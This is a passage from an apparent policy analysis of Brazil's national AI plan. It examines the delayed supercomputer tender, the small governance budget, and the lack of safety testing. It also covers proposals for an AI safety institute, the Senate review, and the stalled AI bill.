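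The winner must support the machine for five years, train Brazilian staff, work with research institutions and contribute to a national set of AI software. These obligations could do more for Brazil's independence than where the machine is assembled. FACC also bars consortia, so one company is responsible for everything. This may exclude groups that need to combine their skills, possibly including Brazilian firms with a foreign partner.

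Until the supercomputer is ready, the supplier must provide temporary computing equal to at least 5% of the accelerators and storage in its bid. FACC extended the deadline for this from 90 to 180 days and allowed the supplier to use a cloud service or its own premises. But Queiroz (2026), in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, found no clear requirement that the temporary equipment be in Brazil. The share is small and the arrangement is temporary, but the first researchers to use the new capacity could end up sending their data abroad, even though the tender documents give dependence on foreign infrastructure as a main reason for the purchase.

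The documents also contradicted each other. One set the supplier's performance guarantee at 10% of the contract and another at 5%, a difference of about R$48 million. Some formulas still gave price its old weight of 30%. On 29 October FACC cancelled the November session and ordered a consolidated version of the technical specifications.

The presidential election added to the uncertainty. Before the run-off on 25 October, Queiroz wondered whether suppliers would hesitate, since Flávio Bolsonaro, the main opposition candidate, had not made clear what he would do with the project.

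When Queiroz wrote on 3 November, FACC had not set a new date. Once it republishes the rules, it must give bidders another 35 working days. If it republished them in the first full week of December, bids could not open until late January 2027. A supplier that took the preferred 360 days to deliver would then miss the government's target of having the machine in operation by the end of that year. The rules allow up to 520 days, so if the contract were signed in March 2027, the machine could arrive in Macaíba as late as August 2028, with testing still to be done and five months of the plan left.

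## How much the plan does about safety

The R$1.8 billion that the ministry first set aside for a supercomputer is about 17 times the budget of the plan's whole regulation and governance axis. That axis has R$103.25 million, or 0.45% of the total. The launch slides of the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia split the sum between five actions:

| Action | R$ million | Target announced in July 2024 |
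|---|---|---|
| 50. Guides to responsible AI | 0.5 | First guide within three months, one for the public sector within six |
| 51. National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI | 40 | Open within 120 days, then publish a study of AI risks within six months |
| 52. Brazilian AI Observatory | 11.75 | Launch within 30 days |
| 53. Research network on AI governance | 26 | In place within 12 months |
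| 54. Network for Brazil's part in international debates | 25 | In place within 12 months |

Little of this money is for AI safety, if that means testing AI systems for serious harm and preventing it, including deliberate misuse and loss of human control. The observatory gathers indicators on how Brazil develops and uses AI, and the two networks bring together researchers on policy. The main safety item is the transparency centre, which gets R$40 million, or 0.17% of the plan's budget, though a small share does not necessarily mean neglect.

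### Which dangers the drafters considered

The official English text of the final version, MCTI and CGEE's *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2025), discusses harms related to disinformation and democracy, racial and gender bias, privacy, disruption to jobs, AI's use of energy and water, and a widening gap between countries. It raises the question of who is legally responsible when a system makes a wrong decision on its own. It also calls for experts to be able to audit AI decisions, particularly in high-risk areas such as health and public security.

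They wrote nothing about testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities, about AI helping someone build a weapon, or about systems that people can no longer control. The closest they came was a remark that global collaboration is crucial for "the mitigation of global risks", but they did not name any of those risks.

The plan mentions cyberattacks only as something AI can help stop. By Johansson Neto and colleagues' count, about 1% of its money goes to cybersecurity, and one R$72 million project would use AI to detect and respond to attacks on federal bodies. This work is useful for protecting government networks, but it does not check whether an AI model could help an attacker.

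One action outside the governance axis involves testing. The government set aside R$15 million for 25 pilot projects by 2026, in which federal bodies would assess an AI tool's viability, risks and benefits before using it widely. Such a pilot could catch a diagnostic tool that misreads scans, but it would show much less about how someone could use the underlying model to cause harm.

The omission is hard to explain by ignorance of what other countries were doing. In a survey of foreign investment, the launch slides list R$18 billion over ten years in the United Kingdom, partly for "the creation of the AI Safety Institute", the first government body of its kind. The final version cites a different British body, the Office for Artificial Intelligence, as a model of governance, along with the White House AI Council and the European Union's AI Office. Neither version proposes a Brazilian safety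 institute.

### The transparency centre

The nearest equivalent is the transparency centre planned for the Federal University of Minas Gerais. MCTI and CGEE assign it to study the "risks, security, transparency, and trustworthiness of AI". Portuguese uses one word, *segurança*, for both safety and security, so the remit may sound narrower in English than it is. The centre's director could probably test advanced models for dangerous abilities without any change to the plan. By April 2025 the ministry expected the centre's full R$40 million to come from the FNDCT as a grant.

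But R$40 million is a small sum for that kind of work. It was worth about $7 million at the exchange rate of late 2024, and it has to last until 2028. Singapore's safety institute gets about $7.5 million a year and the British one more than $65 million, according to an American think tank's table reprinted in 2025 by CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank on international relations. A university could support a good research group with that money, though hardly one that regularly tests every leading model.

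The centre was also late. The 120-day deadline, counted from the launch, passed in November 2024, but the final version of the plan, from June 2025, still describes the centre as yet to be created. The study of AI risks, due six months after the centre opened, was therefore delayed too. This delay matters more than the missed deadlines common in programmes of this size, because so much of what the plan does about safety depends on this one project.

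### The proposal for a safety institute

The table appears in a proposal for a Brazilian AI Safety and Opportunities Institute, which ITS Rio wrote with support from CEBRI. It states that Brazil has no AI safety institute. Brazil endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risks that governments adopted at the British summit of November 2023, but it is not among the ten members that the proposal lists for the international network of such institutes. The list includes Kenya, although the table shows no institute there.

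ITS Rio argues that existing bodies each cover only part of the field. Inmetro, the national metrology institute, works on standards and does some research on reliable AI. The data protection authority, ANPD, deals with AI that involves personal data. Congress is debating a regulator with the power to audit and punish. Brazil lacks a source of independent technical evidence that all of them could use, and experts are too scarce for each body to hire its own.

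The institute would have three functions:

- research, for which the proposal cites the safety evaluations of advanced models that foreign institutes carry out
- practical guidance, such as testing methods and technical protocols
- cooperation between government, companies and universities, and with institutes abroad.

The institute would advise but have no power to regulate. It would mostly adapt other institutes' existing methods to save money and time.

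ITS Rio found it harder to decide who should run the institute. An independent centre governed by several sectors would be harder for any one group to capture, but officials would find it harder to take part formally. A government body open to outsiders would avoid that problem, but might struggle to raise money from outside the state. In March 2025 the think tanks put a draft to more than 25 people in Brazil, two thirds of them from government organisations. Participants preferred a link to a government body, with flexible funding, and suggested building on Inmetro. They also warned that the new institute might duplicate the transparency centre. One way to avoid this could be to give the transparency centre the institute's functions and a larger budget.

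The proposal is only a partial criticism of the plan. ITS Rio added "Opportunities" to the proposed institute's name because it thought the first institutes had focused too much on risk, and it reports a growing concern that talk of existential threats exaggerates the danger. People at the consultation instead wanted the institute to keep to safety, in the form of "red lines" that AI must not cross. The examples were mass surveillance and social scoring, which a government can forbid, whereas finding a model's dangerous abilities requires testing.

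Microsoft paid for part of the work and is an associate company of CEBRI, as are Google and Amazon Web Services. A company may well prefer an adviser to a regulator, but the funding need not explain why ITS Rio chose an adviser, since most of the foreign institutes on which it based its design also lack regulatory powers.

### What the senators found missing

Marcos Pontes, who gave risk management the lowest mark in his Senate review, is harsher. In the Senado Federal report, he writes that the EBIA and the PBIA identify ethical, regulatory and operational risks but set out no systematic method for managing them. He found no sign of regular stress tests, no contingency plans for critical failures, and no public record of incidents and how officials handled them. He was particularly worried about contracts in which the supplier knows far more about the technology than the public body buying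 it.

Risk management, as he uses the term, covers both ordinary project management and harm from AI systems. The project management part includes whether officials have foreseen what could stop the policy from meeting its goals, and a plan for building roads could fail on the same grounds. The harm he has in mind is especially in health, social assistance, education and the environment. The low mark therefore covers more than AI safety.

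Pontes credits the public hearings with useful evidence on ethical risks. He proposes independent audits of algorithms, impact assessments before and during use, and procedures for responding quickly when something goes badly wrong. One of his six recommendations to the president is for further rules on audits and impact assessments. He suggests that Brazil's existing applied AI research centres could check whether systems comply with the law, but does not mention the transparency centre, which the ministry had designed for closely related work.

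He is concerned throughout with systems in use, especially in public services, and does not discuss the misuse of advanced models to make weapons or the loss of human control. The academics who criticised the plan, including Martins and Tonini, were mainly concerned with democratic control. The case that the plan neglects the most serious dangers therefore rests mainly on the plan's text and budget. Neither the Senate review nor the institute proposal makes that case directly.

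### Is safety a matter for the AI bill?

The best defence of the plan is that safety rules belong in legislation, because a law, unlike a spending plan, can oblige a private company to test its products. The ministry called the plan's fifth axis "support" for the regulatory process and pointed to Bill 2338, which the Senate passed in December 2024.

On paper, the bill addresses many of Pontes's complaints. By his account in the Senado Federal report, the more harm a system could do, the stricter the duties it imposes. Developers and users of AI would have to meet requirements on testing before deployment, technical reliability, cybersecurity and incident handling. For high-risk systems, they would also have to record harmful events, provide channels for reporting faults, and allow people to intervene, including by immediately suspending a system that causes proven or potentially irreversible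 damage.

But the bill is not law. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. The text was still being drafted and depended on prior talks with the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported. On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). A separate bill on the governance of AI in the public sector was also before Congress.

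The bill's delay in the Chamber weakens the defence considerably, because the ministry started most of the plan's actions without waiting for the law. Officials can already introduce AI in hospitals and schools under data protection law and administrative rules, without meeting the specific duties in the bill. The ministry does not control the Chamber's timetable, but it could have made similar tests a condition of its own grants and projects.

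A second defence, that the plan exists to build capacity, is weaker than it first appears because testing advanced AI is itself a capacity. It requires computing power, specialised staff and practice, and a regulator would need all three on the day the bill came into force. Pontes found that the state had few AI specialists and no continuing national programme to train people such as AI auditors. The ministry aimed to train 115,000 federal employees by 2026 with R$7.5 million, or about R$65 each, which may pay for a short introductory course but won't produce auditors.

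Somebody in Brazil has to test models that work in Portuguese, including the ones the government is paying to develop. They can use methods that institutes abroad already publish, so Brazil does not need to test every foreign model from scratch. ITS Rio's proposal relies on this.

### Santos and Lula on the risks

In her preface to the final version, Luciana Santos wrote that AI brings "both opportunities and challenges". The only challenge she discussed was employment. "We are attentive to the potential impacts on the job market", she wrote, and she offered training and new jobs in response. When Lula asked for the plan in March 2024, he wanted technology guided by ethical and non-discriminatory principles.

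By June 2026 Lula was speaking quite differently, and warned of a "monster" that could escape human control. The plan, his government's main AI programme, has no specific action to address this danger. His warning came nearly two years after the launch, so it is weak evidence of what the government believed in 2024, but it makes the omission harder to defend now.

The ministry could add one without starting again. It has promised to keep updating the list of actions, and a government working group can propose changes to the plan and must report on it every year. MCTI's *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos*, a presentation from August 2025, lists the group's 15 members, which include the justice and foreign ministries and the main funding bodies. The group does not include the data protection authority, the defence ministry, the president's Institutional Security Cabinet, or any university or civil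 society group, although the July 2024 proposal had promised academics and civil society seats on the plan's governing bodies.
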